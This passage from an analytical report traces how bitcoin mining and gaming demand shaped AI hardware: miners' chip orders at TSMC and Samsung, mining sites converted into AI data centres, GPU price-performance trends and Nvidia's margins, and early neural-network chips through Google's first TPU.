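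Mining orders mostly filled machines that would otherwise have stood idle. TSMC (2018) reported that mining had partly made up for the usual drop in phone orders in the first quarter of 2018. This demand helped pay for the factories, but it sometimes came at a bad time for AI. In April 2018, TSMC's 16 and 12 nm lines were fully booked, so miners were competing for wafers with buyers of Nvidia's P100 and V100, which used those processes.

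Bitmain's next orders were for 7 nm chips. By June 2018 it had $652.9 million in advance payments with TSMC, some of it possibly for a 7 nm mining chip, according to *Unboxing Bitmain's IPO (Part 2)* (2018) by BitMEX Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. These payments equaled less than 6% of what TSMC planned to invest that year. TSMC had begun volume production at 7 nm by April, and most of the early 7 nm chips went into iPhones.

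TSMC was right to be cautious. Bitmain said in its prospectus that it had placed large orders in early 2018 because it expected strong growth, but sales slowed as cryptocurrency prices fell. It lost $395 million in the second quarter. Over eighteen months it wrote off $493.1 million of unsold stock and payments to TSMC. BitMEX Research blamed the loss mainly on mining chips that did not work, although some of it could equally have come from ordering too many working chips. In January 2019 Wei described a sudden drop in demand from miners. TSMC's high-performance computing revenue fell in 2018 with mining included, but grew slightly without it.

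### Samsung's first 3 nm chips

The case that miners helped a new manufacturing process is stronger at Samsung. In June 2022 the company became the first foundry to begin 3 nm production, using a new kind of transistor called gate-all-around. The gate switches a transistor on and off, and in this design it surrounds the current's path on every side, which reduces leakage. The first customer was PanSemi, a Chinese designer of Bitcoin mining chips, according to *Samsung's 3nm trial production run this week to make Bitcoin miner chips* (Matei, 2022), which cites the Korean outlet The Elec. The run was a trial because too few of the chips worked for mass production.

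A year later the analysis company TechInsights found one of Samsung's 3 nm chips in a mining machine from another Chinese company, MicroBT. James (2023), in *TSMC Goes Big, Samsung Small at 3 nm*, called the chip a "pipe-cleaner product", an easy-to-make chip that a foundry uses to test a new production line. It had no SRAM, the fast memory that most processors contain, so less could go wrong.

The small size of mining chips helps even more. On a new process with 2 random defects per square centimetre, 73% of 16-square-millimetre mining ASICs would be free of defects, compared with 14% of phone processors and about one in 200,000 chips the size of Nvidia's GP100. A foundry can therefore sell mining chips from such a process long before it could sell chips to AI companies.

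An analyst quoted by TechPowerUp said Samsung wanted as many customers as possible so that it could improve the process. Miners gave it early orders and probably some useful experience, but not much volume, at least at first. Gizchina's *Samsung releases 3nm chips in very limited quantities* relayed a Nikkei report that Samsung was making the chips at Hwaseong, where it normally develops new processes, rather than at its main production site.

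AI chips did not soon follow either. *Samsung Lines Up First Server Customer For 3nm Fabs* (Shilov, 2023) reported that in October 2023, more than a year after production began, Samsung's process was still mostly making small mining chips. Samsung had just won its first order for a server chip with HBM. A mining chip without SRAM also doesn't test how well a process can make on-chip memory, which is one of the hardest problems. On-chip memory took up a third of Google's first TPU. When Nvidia used a 3 nm process for its Rubin chips, it chose TSMC's, which used an older kind of transistor and had matured through iPhone orders.

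The Chinese foundry SMIC did something similar. TechInsights first found SMIC's 7 nm process in a Bitcoin mining chip from MinerVa. DIGITIMES cited analysts who warned that such a find proves a foundry can make the chip, but not that enough of the chips work for the process to be profitable.

### Miners' own AI chips

In April 2018 Wei told investors that he expected TSMC's mining customers to move slowly into AI. Bitmain and Canaan, two of the largest, both tried. Bitmain launched its Sophon line in 2017 with a neural-network chip for data centres, and later versions went mainly into products such as video-analysis equipment. Canaan, which grew out of the Avalon mining business, followed in 2018 with the Kendryte K210, a small, cheap chip that could recognise faces or spoken commands in household devices.

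Neither line earned much compared with mining. In the first half of 2018, Bitmain brought in about $160 million from everything other than mining hardware, including mining pool fees and coins it had mined itself, so Sophon must have brought in less than that. Bitmain had hoped to raise as much as $3 billion from its share sale, but it let the application lapse in March 2019, according to The Star's *Crypto mining giant Bitmain lets Hong Kong IPO application lapse* (2019). That left it with much less money to compete with Nvidia for long.

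The Sophon chips ended up with Sophgo, a company affiliated with Bitmain. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after a chip it had made for the company turned out to match one in a Huawei AI processor. US export rules bar Huawei from using TSMC. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but the US government put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Later that year Canaan announced that it would close its AI chip business, which had brought in less than $1 million in 2024 while accounting for about 15% of the company's operating expenses.

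Both companies knew how to get a chip made quickly at TSMC and had cash from mining. But they had no software comparable to CUDA and no large group of programmers already using their products. Miners will buy any machine that makes more guesses per dollar, but AI developers also have to rewrite and test their programs for a new chip.

Some mining money reached AI through firms that design chips for others. Alchip and Global Unichip (GUC), both from Taiwan, turn a client's circuits into a layout that TSMC can print and then manage production. Both worked on mining chips during the boom and on AI chips afterwards. Engineers who have taken a mining chip through a new manufacturing process can use that experience for the next client. But a mining chip is mostly one small circuit copied many times, and Xie and colleagues found that layout costs depend on the number of different gates (the simplest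 switching circuits), not the total number. The firms therefore learned less from mining work than the size of the orders might suggest. They also had other clients, so they probably didn't need miners to survive.

### What a mining site offers

A large Bitcoin mine and an AI data centre both need a lot of electricity in one place. The miner has already bought or leased the land, signed a contract with the power company and paid for a substation, which lowers the transmission line's voltage to a level that equipment can use. Miners chose their sites for cheap power and cared little about distance from cities. Companies that train AI models can do the same, because no user is waiting for an answer during training.

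The buildings are less useful. In late 2024, the data-centre magazine DCD described typical mines as having thin walls, low security and little backup equipment. To convert one for AI, Core Scientific adds chillers, batteries, generators and systems that keep the power steady. Mines send and receive very little data, so a converted site may also need new fibre-optic lines to the outside and fast networks between the chips.

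The standards differ because AI equipment costs far more per megawatt. At $2,100 each, enough Antminer S9s to use a megawatt cost about $1.6 million. If a B200 uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, a megawatt can power 500 of them, which cost between $15 million and $20 million. Miners can switch off for an hour when electricity is expensive and lose only an hour's income. An AI company that does the same idles equipment worth about ten times as much, and overheating can damage a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

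A data centre built to the Tier III standard costs $10 million to $12 million per megawatt. The standard lets staff repair any part of the power or cooling system without switching off the computers. Adam Sullivan, Core Scientific's chief executive, told DCD that many AI customers would accept something a few million dollars cheaper. AI developers save copies of a model during training, so a power cut destroys only the last few minutes of work.

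Conversion also reduces a site's capacity. Corey Needles of Northern Data, another company with roots in mining, said that a 55-megawatt mine would make a Tier III data centre of half that capacity or less, because the extra equipment takes up so much land. At the middle of the price range, 27 megawatts would cost about $300 million.

The main attraction of mining sites is speed. Sullivan said that developers starting new projects in late 2024 would finish them in about 2028. Core Scientific signed its first large AI contract in June 2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was charging customers for 485 megawatts, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). If four years is typical for a new project, using existing sites saved Core Scientific's customers roughly a year and a half. This estimate relies partly on Sullivan,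 who has mining sites to rent out.

### The companies and their contracts

CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to AI developers, began by mining Ethereum. It kept its GPUs at Core Scientific's sites from 2019 until 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining. It then returned as an AI company and rented space at some of the same sites. Microsoft became one of CoreWeave's largest customers.

The next table gives terms that former or current miners announced in 2025. The megawatts are for the tenants' computers and exclude cooling.

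| Company | Tenant | Megawatts | Value | Length | Planned delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | 590 | $10.2 billion | 12 years | by early 2027 |
| IREN | Microsoft | 200 | $9.7 billion | 5 years | during 2026 |
| TeraWulf | Fluidstack | over 360 | $6.7 billion | 10 years | during 2026 |
| Cipher | Amazon | 300 | $5.5 billion | 15 years | second half of 2026 |
| Cipher | Fluidstack | 168 | $3.0 billion | 10 years | autumn 2026 |

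Four of the five contracts are worth between $17 million and $19 million per megawatt. IREN's is worth more than $48 million per megawatt, over a much shorter period, because IREN buys the GPUs and rents them to Microsoft along with the building. The other companies provide the space, power and cooling, and their tenants bring their own computers. One tenant, Fluidstack, is a young AI cloud company, so Google promised to cover part of its rent if Fluidstack failed to pay.

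TeraWulf and IREN are putting most of this capacity in new halls next to their mines, where they can reuse the land and the grid connection. Crusoe has moved further from its origins. It started in 2018 by mining with natural gas that oil companies would otherwise have burned off, and it sold its mining business in 2025. Mining gave Crusoe experience in finding power quickly, but its largest AI project did not reuse a mining site. That project, a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI, is a new development with billions of dollars from outside investors.

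Mining income also pays for some of the building work. Riot, another large miner, sold 20,264 bitcoins for about $1.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and put most of the money towards data centres, according to NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B* (2026). At $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, $1.5 billion would build 125 to 150 megawatts. Such sales are the most direct transfer of money from cryptocurrency to AI. Many other listed miners have sold bitcoins for the same purpose, according to Schwab Asset Management's *Bitcoin Mining Economics and the Pivot to AI*.

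Schwab's analysts also compared what a data centre would earn per megawatt-hour of electricity from AI and from mining. Running trained AI models earned the most and mining came second, while training models lost money because its costs come long before any sales. A miner that only rents out its building avoids that loss, because the tenant pays the same rent whether it trains models or runs them.

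In February 2026 Ansari (2026), of the financial data company S&P Global, collected analysts' forecasts of how much of each miner's revenue would come from AI and similar computing that year. The forecasts were 71% each for IREN and Core Scientific, 70% for TeraWulf, 34% for Cipher and 13% for Riot. In 2024 none of the first four had earned more than 5% of its revenue that way.

### How much is running

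Of the companies in the table, Core Scientific had made the most visible progress in fulfilling its contracts by November 2026. Its 485 megawatts equalled about four-fifths of what it had promised CoreWeave. They brought in $215.4 million in the third quarter, or about $1.8 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, rent would cover a building cost of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt in about six years, not counting electricity, staff or interest.

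Cipher received its first rent from high-performance computing only in that quarter, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Hut 8 (2026), another miner, was still working to deliver its contracted projects. Riot's contracts had reached $38 billion. If they are worth about as much per megawatt as most of those in the table, they cover around 2 gigawatts, or less if the leases are longer.

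An estimate of the miners' share of all AI computing can start from the roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. If each uses 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including its part of the server and network, they need 20 to 30 gigawatts. If the number of chips grows by 50% to 100% over the next year, the total reaches 30 to 60 gigawatts in late 2026.

Core Scientific's running capacity is then about 1% of the total. If every contract in the table were running on schedule, the five would supply 1.6 gigawatts, or 3% to 5% of the total. Other former mining sites would add to this, while delays would reduce it. Riot's 2 gigawatts would more than double the contracted capacity, but the total will also have grown by the time Riot's capacity is running.

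Some of that power might have reached AI without miners. Mining paid for something that AI could use years later if a power company built a new line and substation for the mine. But if the line already had spare capacity, the miner may only have reserved it first, and an AI company now pays to take it over. Either way, the old sites mainly save AI companies time. They do not seem to be a bargain, since the rent is high enough for mine owners to give up mining.

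## What happened to the price of computing

Shared designs, factories and power connections made AI computing cheaper for buyers only if sellers passed on some of the savings. From 2006 to 2021, when gamers were the main customers for GPUs, the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years. From 2023 to 2025, when AI companies were the main customers, it doubled about every 1.7 years. Much of the apparent speed-up comes from differences in how the two rates were measured and from new kinds of arithmetic. Nvidia kept a growing share of each sale, and in 2026 AI companies' demand for memory raised the prices gamers pay.

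### How to measure price-performance

Price-performance is the number of calculations a chip can do per second, divided by its price. If a card costs $1,000 and does 10 trillion calculations per second, it provides 10 billion per dollar. If its successor costs $1,600 and does 20 trillion, it provides 12.5 billion per dollar. The new card is twice as fast, but its price-performance is only 25% better.

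Shops publish the prices of gaming cards, but Nvidia rarely announces a price for its best data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected data on 102 models for *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* but had to leave about a third of them out of their price calculations. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid $30,000 for an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip before Blackwell, in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, so a Google TPU looks cheaper than it would be for an outside buyer.

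Chips also calculate faster with shorter numbers. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the same chip was on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit matrix arithmetic as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit. Those gains equal several years of normal progress, but a designer can switch to each shorter format only once.

In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B200 does 2,250 trillion calculations per second, about 118 times as many as the P100 did eight years earlier. At a trade show in 2024, Nvidia presented the gain as thousandfold, from 19 trillion to 20,000 trillion. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 with 4-bit arithmetic on the B200. The B200 figure also assumes that at least half of the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip.

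Peak speed also leaves out memory. Across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit calculation speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, but memory speed per dollar grew by only 8% and memory size per dollar by 9%. Over those 18 years, calculation speed per dollar rose more than 400-fold and memory speed per dollar about 4-fold. The cost of running a program that spends most of its time waiting for data has therefore fallen far less than one would estimate from peak speed.

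A chip is also only part of a working system. In one comparison, Epoch AI calculates a price per GPU by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at only 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, so halving their price would reduce the total by 30%.

A chip that offers more computing per dollar on paper can cost more to use for real programs. Nvidia's GB300 nominally offers about a third more computing per dollar than the GB200, which contains B200 GPUs. But in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, running a large Chinese language model cost $0.80 per million tokens (pieces of words) on the B200 and $0.88 on the GB300. That result is for one model at one speed.

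### The main estimates

Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021 is the longest record of the gaming period. In 32-bit arithmetic, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For 26 GPUs that researchers had used in important machine-learning papers, it doubled every 2.07 years, with a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had moved to better cards over time, which would make progress look faster than it was.

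In a 2023 study, Epoch AI looked at chips commonly used for machine learning, 33 of which had usable prices. When a chip could only be rented, Epoch AI estimated its price from Google's cloud prices, assuming a 40% profit margin.

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT included only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Chips from before 2016 had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, so the researchers used those chips' 32-bit speeds. They did not adjust prices for inflation, which makes progress look slightly slower.

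For its latest estimate, Epoch AI divided the total computing power that designers sold each quarter by what buyers spent on it, so chips that sold more count for more. To compare different number formats, it multiplied calculations per second by the number of bits in each number, so two 8-bit calculations count the same as one 16-bit calculation.

| Hardware | Period | Arithmetic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
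|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 26 of those GPUs, used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 years |
| 33 machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 24 AI chips, weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | adjusted for number length | 49% | 1.7 years |

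The MIT group counts matrix units and ordinary calculating units together because they share the limited space on a chip. Epoch AI's earlier work tracked them separately and covered about 170 devices, including some that few people used. The MIT group says these differences explain why Epoch AI's data give a rate of only 30% a year for 16-bit arithmetic.

### Game cards and data-centre cards

None of these studies gives a doubling time for gaming cards alone. The estimate for the 470 GPUs comes closest, although they include some professional and data-centre cards. Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of 32-bit computing fell by about 24% a year across laptop, desktop, workstation and data-centre GPUs. At that rate, computing per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years.

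The table compares individual chips by millions of calculations per second per dollar, pairing them to roughly separate the two markets. The 2010 pair is the GTX 580 gaming card and the Tesla C2050. The best chip by this measure in Epoch AI's 2023 study was another gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. Epoch AI's figure for it covers two years of use and is equivalent to about 67,000 million calculations per second per dollar. The table also includes an H100 at $30,000.

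| | 2010 | 2022–2023 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards, 32-bit | 3,169 | about 67,000 | 2.7 years |
| Data-centre cards, ordinary 32-bit | 412 | about 2,200 | 5.4 years |
| Data-centre cards, 16-bit matrix units in 2023 | 412 | about 33,000 | 2.1 years |

These rows describe single chips, and AMD's chip reaches its peak speed only if each calculating unit can always start two instructions at once. Still, the difference between the two data-centre rows is large. Without matrix units and shorter numbers, an H100 provided only about five times as much computing per dollar as a Tesla card from 2010. It provided less per dollar than the GTX 580, or about the same after inflation.

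The studies also don't capture the change for AI developers who moved from one market to the other. A researcher who bought a GTX 580 in 2010 and an H100 in 2023 got about ten times as many calculations per dollar from the newer chip, even using its 16-bit matrix units. Calculations per dollar therefore doubled every 3.8 years, more slowly than at any rate in the studies. But much of what H100 buyers pay for is its 80 GB of memory, compared with the GTX 580's 1.5 GB, and its ability to exchange data quickly with thousands of other chips. Epoch AI warned that some chips with excellent price-performance may be too unreliable, or have links too slow, for large clusters.

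### When AI companies became the main customers

Nvidia's data-centre sales overtook its gaming sales in fiscal 2023, which was mostly 2022. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar grew 33% a year from 2006 to 2021, before the change, and 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after it. But the earlier study gave every GPU model equal weight and counted only 32-bit arithmetic. Its estimate for machine-learning GPUs, 40% a year, is a better comparison. The uncertainty range is 25% to 57% for that estimate and 36% to 66% for the later period, so the two rates may well be the same.

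The later figure also depends heavily on one new generation of chips, Blackwell. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The next table shows Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

| Chip | First sold | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
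| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 0.06 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 0.63 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.80 in 2023, 1.00 in 2025 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 5.88 |

Price-performance rose 37-fold from the P100 to the GB300, or about 49% a year. It rose roughly tenfold in the four years between the P100 and the A100, while gamers were still Nvidia's main customers, and roughly fourfold in the five years after that. By these figures, progress slowed as AI companies replaced gamers as the main customers, whereas the comparison between Epoch AI's two studies suggests it sped up.

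The fast early gains had other causes besides gamers. Nvidia added matrix units for neural networks in 2017 and moved from a 16 nm process to 7 nm, which phone makers had been the first to use. The H100, GB200 and GB300 all use processes from TSMC's 5 nm family, so Nvidia got the later gains by putting two large pieces of silicon in each package and adding faster 4-bit arithmetic.

The GB300's place in the table depends on that 4-bit arithmetic. Halving the length of the numbers normally doubles a chip's speed, but the GB300's GPU does 14,000 trillion 4-bit calculations per second and only 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. For a buyer who needs 8-bit arithmetic, its score would fall from 2.33 to about 1.5, below the GB200's.

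Price-performance kept improving after gamers became a small part of the market, but this doesn't prove that AI buyers had never depended on them. Manufacturing processes, number formats and the amount AI companies spent all changed in the same years. Blackwell also builds on software and circuits that Nvidia developed when gamers supplied most of its revenue. A cleaner test would compare two similar lines of chips, only one of which had ever had gaming customers. Google's TPUs are the closest to a line without them, but the table's TPU figure is based on what Google pays, while its Nvidia figures are based on what Nvidia charges.

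### Cost and price

The difference between what a chip costs to make and what it sells for has grown. If *c* is the manufacturing cost and *m* is the gross margin, then

price = *c* / (1 − *m*)

A product that costs $100 to make sells for $228 at NVIDIA's fiscal 2016 gross margin of 56%, and for $400 at its late 2026 margin of about 75%.

Suppose that better manufacturing halves the cost of a given amount of computing, from $100 to $50. With a 56% margin, the price would fall from $228 to $114. If the margin rises to 75% at the same time, the price falls only to $200, saving the buyer 12%. At a 75% margin, the cost has to fall by at least 43% to keep the price from rising above $228.

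Nvidia's margin fell in fiscal 2023, when gaming sales slumped, then rose by about 16 points the next year as orders for AI chips increased sharply. Overall, it rose from 56% to 75%, which multiplied the price of a product with the same manufacturing cost by about 1.76. If price-performance doubles every two years, that increase cancels about 19 months of progress.

The company-wide figures probably overstate the change for AI buyers. Most of Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2016 were gaming products, and data-centre products very likely had above-average margins even then. The B200 gives a more direct measure, with a margin of around 80% on the chip itself by Epoch AI's estimates of its cost and price. At a 56% margin it would sell for about $14,600, less than half its estimated price. But most customers buy whole servers or racks, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's margins on those are lower.

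Research spending, which comes out of gross profit, explains little of the increase. Nvidia spent 27% of its revenue on R&D in fiscal 2016 and 10% in fiscal 2025. The share of revenue left after manufacturing and research rose from about 30% to 65%.

Sharing a chip design with gamers can now save AI buyers only a limited amount. Nvidia's total R&D spending in fiscal 2025 equalled 11% of its data-centre revenue. If gamers had paid for all of it and Nvidia had passed on the whole saving, AI buyers would have paid about 11% less. They would have saved far more if Nvidia had sold at its fiscal 2016 gross margin.

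### Dearer game cards

Since 2025, AI companies and gamers have competed most directly for memory. The four largest designers of AI chips spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before, according to Epoch AI, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The companies that make HBM also supply the memory in gaming graphics cards, PCs and phones.

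AI buyers can outbid other memory buyers because memory is a small part of what they pay for a chip. If the price of the HBM in a B200 doubled and Nvidia passed on exactly the extra cost, the chip would cost 7% to 10% more. A maker of cheap game cards or consoles is much less able to absorb an increase in memory prices.

Nvidia also has a reason to favour AI chips when TSMC's factories are full. A wafer holds about 60 of the pieces of silicon used in the B200, and each B200 needs two. If 60% of the pieces work, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, a wafer yields 18 B200s, worth $540,000 to $720,000 in total. The same wafer would hold about 150 of the smaller chips used in the RTX 5080, a high-end game card with a list price of about $1,000. Even if every chip worked and Nvidia received the full price of each card, the wafer would bring in only about $150,000. However, Nvidia can't simply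 switch wafers from game cards to B200s, because each B200 also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging.

Prices of some graphics cards drifted down in early 2026. But Nvidia told investors that high memory and system prices had slowed demand for consumer PCs in the quarter to April, as Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA Moves Gaming Segment Under “Edge Computing”*. In July, Nvidia raised card prices by up to 30%, its third increase that year, according to Saleem's *NVIDIA Hikes Graphics Card Prices For The Third Time This Year* (2026).

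In China, the card maker MSI raised the price of two versions of the RTX 5080 from 9,999 to 11,999 yuan, an increase of about $296, according to TechSpot's *Graphics card prices jump by up to 20% in China* (2026). The card has 16 GB of memory, so the increase comes to about $18 per gigabyte, slightly more than the $14 to $17 that Epoch AI assumed Nvidia paid for a gigabyte of HBM in the B200. Either ordinary graphics memory had become unusually expensive, or some of the increase was extra profit. Chinese shops were also stockpiling cards at the time, which would have pushed prices up.

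For TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026), Tim Schiesser looked up the cheapest available version of each card in ten countries. Prices had risen 15% in a month, with GeForce cards affected most. Schiesser attributed the increase mainly to memory. If gaming price-performance doubles every two and a half years, a 15% increase cancels about six months of progress.

By November the increases were larger. TechRadar's *Nvidia GPU price hike rumor* reported an unconfirmed claim that MSI would raise the price of the RTX 5080 by as much as $1,200, to about $3,000. If those figures are right, the card was already selling for around $1,800, which would cancel about two years of progress. Students and small labs that use gaming cards for AI pay these prices too, as they did during the mining booms.

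Other electronics also became more expensive. Microsoft raised the prices of its Xbox Series X and S consoles by $100 to $150 in June, according to Push Square's *PS5 Costs Too Much* (2026). Sony said it did not want to sell hardware "at significant losses" (Lowry, *PlayStation maker Sony wants to avoid selling hardware "at significant losses"*, 2026). Apple also raised prices. The News International's *Why tech firms are blaming AI for the massive surge* (2026) attributed the increases to memory makers supplying AI companies instead of consumer electronics.

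The memory shortage is only one cause of rising prices, and companies have an interest in blaming it for increases that customers dislike. TechRadar's *‘Every price rise this generation has been a test'*, which draws on interviews with four industry analysts, describes the AI boom as only part of the reason consoles now get more expensive with age. An American analyst said gaming hardware costs had risen 16% in 2026, and Samsung expected conditions to get worse in 2027, according to GamesRadar+'s *Gaming hardware costs have gone up 16% just in 2026*.

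AI buyers may soon pay more too. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that in November 2026 rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027. Epoch AI's price-performance figures stop at the end of 2025, so they exclude the 2026 increases.

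## Would AI buyers have paid for the hardware themselves?

AI companies can now outbid gamers for memory and factory space. Before 2012 there were hardly any AI companies, and researchers who wanted fast hardware for neural networks mostly used chips whose development other buyers had paid for. Without gamers, AI buyers would probably have paid for that development themselves eventually, but it is harder to say how much later.

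Companies have tried to sell chips made only for neural networks in two periods, around 1990 and since about 2014. Few customers bought the early chips. Google built the most successful of the later ones for its own use.

### Consumers, public research or AI demand

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that AI needed a consumer market for the hardware it used. In a hardware lottery, a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that lost for a long time. Researchers had back-propagation in the 1960s and reinvented it twice, and by 1989 they had used it to train networks that recognise pictures. Most of the field ignored deep networks for another two decades.

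Hooker largely blames the CPU, which moves data to and from memory through one narrow channel and so multiplies large matrices slowly. Engineers built special chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market, these had too few buyers to survive. Researchers then found that chips designed for games could train networks, which Hooker calls a "hardware fluke".

Others give more of the credit to public research. Dally and Hanrahan trace GPU computing to publicly funded work at Stanford, and the US Navy paid for a neural-network computer at Berkeley in the 1990s. The best argument for this view is that governments will pay for ideas years before anyone can sell them. But they also pay for ideas that fail, such as the Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the 1980s funded by DARPA, whose maker went bankrupt after the money ran out. Public research produced some of the ideas, but it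 doesn't explain who paid to make cheap chips by the million.

Demand for AI might also soon have led companies to design chips for it. A company with a large enough computing bill can save money by designing a chip, even if it never sells one. A yearly bill of twice the design cost may be enough, by Xie and colleagues' rule of thumb. Gaming cards may even have discouraged companies from designing custom AI chips, since a new chip had to beat cheap GPUs as well as CPUs.

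Hooker's argument is mostly about the years before 2012, and the argument from AI demand is mostly about the years after. The two arguments conflict on whether AI demand would have existed if researchers had not first got good results on GPUs.

### Neural-network chips before 2000

Around 1990, companies in the United States, Europe and Japan were making chips for neural networks. A list from SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, includes products from Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips and Texas Instruments. The table covers five chips from the period. Speeds are in connections per second, where a connection means multiplying one input by one weight and adding the result to a total.

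| Chip | Maker | Date | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETANN | Intel | 1989 | 2 billion | Intel replaced it with the Ni1000 |
| CNAPS | Adaptive Solutions | 1991 | 1.2 billion | customers stopped buying it around 1996 |
| SYNAPSE-1 | Siemens | about 1991 | 5 billion | lost out to general-purpose chips |
| Ni1000 | Intel | by 1996 | 10 billion | lost out to general-purpose chips |
| T0 | Berkeley | 1995 | over 1 billion weight updates with four chips | over 50 systems for researchers |

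Intel's ETANN chip calculated with voltages and currents instead of digital numbers, which made it fast but sensitive to temperature. It held about 10,000 weights. The Computer History Museum reports at least one attempt to use it in a missile's guidance system, but neural networks had few practical uses at the time. The columnist John Dvorak wrote that "nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing". Intel had plenty of money and its own factories, so a lack of funds can't explain why the ETANN failed.

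Dan Hammerstrom, who worked on the CNAPS chip of Adaptive Solutions, a small Oregon company, explained in 2007 why it failed (Hammerstrom, in *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures*). The chip had 80 small processors but needed only 64 to work, so the company could sell chips with some defects. Each chip was an inch wide, so only 12 fitted on a wafer. Before the launch, the chip's manufacturer went out of business, and Adaptive Solutions hired four of its staff, Tech Monitor reported.

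About two years after the launch, Adaptive Solutions cut its entry price from $55,000 to $35,000. According to Tech Monitor, it had begun to advertise the product as a cheap parallel computer because neural networks were out of fashion. One of its best sellers was a card that sped up Photoshop. The company found some customers outside AI, but not enough to pay for new versions that could keep ahead of ordinary PCs.

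According to Hammerstrom, CNAPS was about 1,000 times as fast as the fastest workstation when it came out. By the mid-1990s, desktop chips were doubling in speed every 18 to 24 months. At the faster of those rates, they would have become about ten times as fast in five years, and CNAPS would still have been about 100 times as fast as they were in 1996. Yet customers stopped buying it that year, after desktop processors had improved and when Intel was about to add instructions that handled several small numbers at once.

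Part of the explanation is Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If *p* is the share of the running time that a special chip can speed up and *s* is how many times faster it makes that part, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Hammerstrom gives the example of a speech-recognition program that spends 20% of its time on work suited to a neural-network chip. If the chip does that work 1,000 times as fast, the whole program runs only 1.25 times as fast. A more flexible chip that runs 80% of the program 20 times as fast makes the whole program about four times as fast.

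According to *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997), much of the computing time in speech recognition went to tasks other than neural networks. A UC Berkeley group therefore designed the T0 as a general processor with extra instructions for networks. Each speech researcher in the project eventually had a workstation with a T0 in it.

Four T0 chips together could update more than a billion weights per second. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues reached up to 5 billion on a GeForce card. At about a fifth of that speed, their record-breaking network would have taken 24 days to train instead of five. The comparison is loose, because the two groups may have counted updates differently and the Berkeley machine could handle only 5 million weights, less than half the size of that network. Still, a publicly funded laboratory in 1997 was not hopelessly far behind the hardware that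 revived neural networks. But it needed five years to design a chip and its software, while the later group could buy a gaming card.

Hammerstrom and Hooker disagree about what held neural networks back. Hammerstrom thought that large networks did not work well enough to justify special chips, and that ordinary chips were fast enough for small ones. Hooker thinks that large networks did not work because researchers lacked suitable chips. AlexNet's success in 2012 supports Hooker, although it also depended on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and nobody had a comparable collection in the early 1990s.

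### Google's first TPU

Google first discussed putting GPUs or custom chips in its data centres in 2006. It decided not to, because the few programs that would benefit could run almost for free on spare capacity in its existing computers. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its speech recognition networks would double the computing its data centres had to do. It responded by building its first TPU (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*).

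Google bought GPUs to train its networks and designed the TPU only to run the trained networks. Its engineers designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months, aiming for ten times as much computing per dollar as a GPU.

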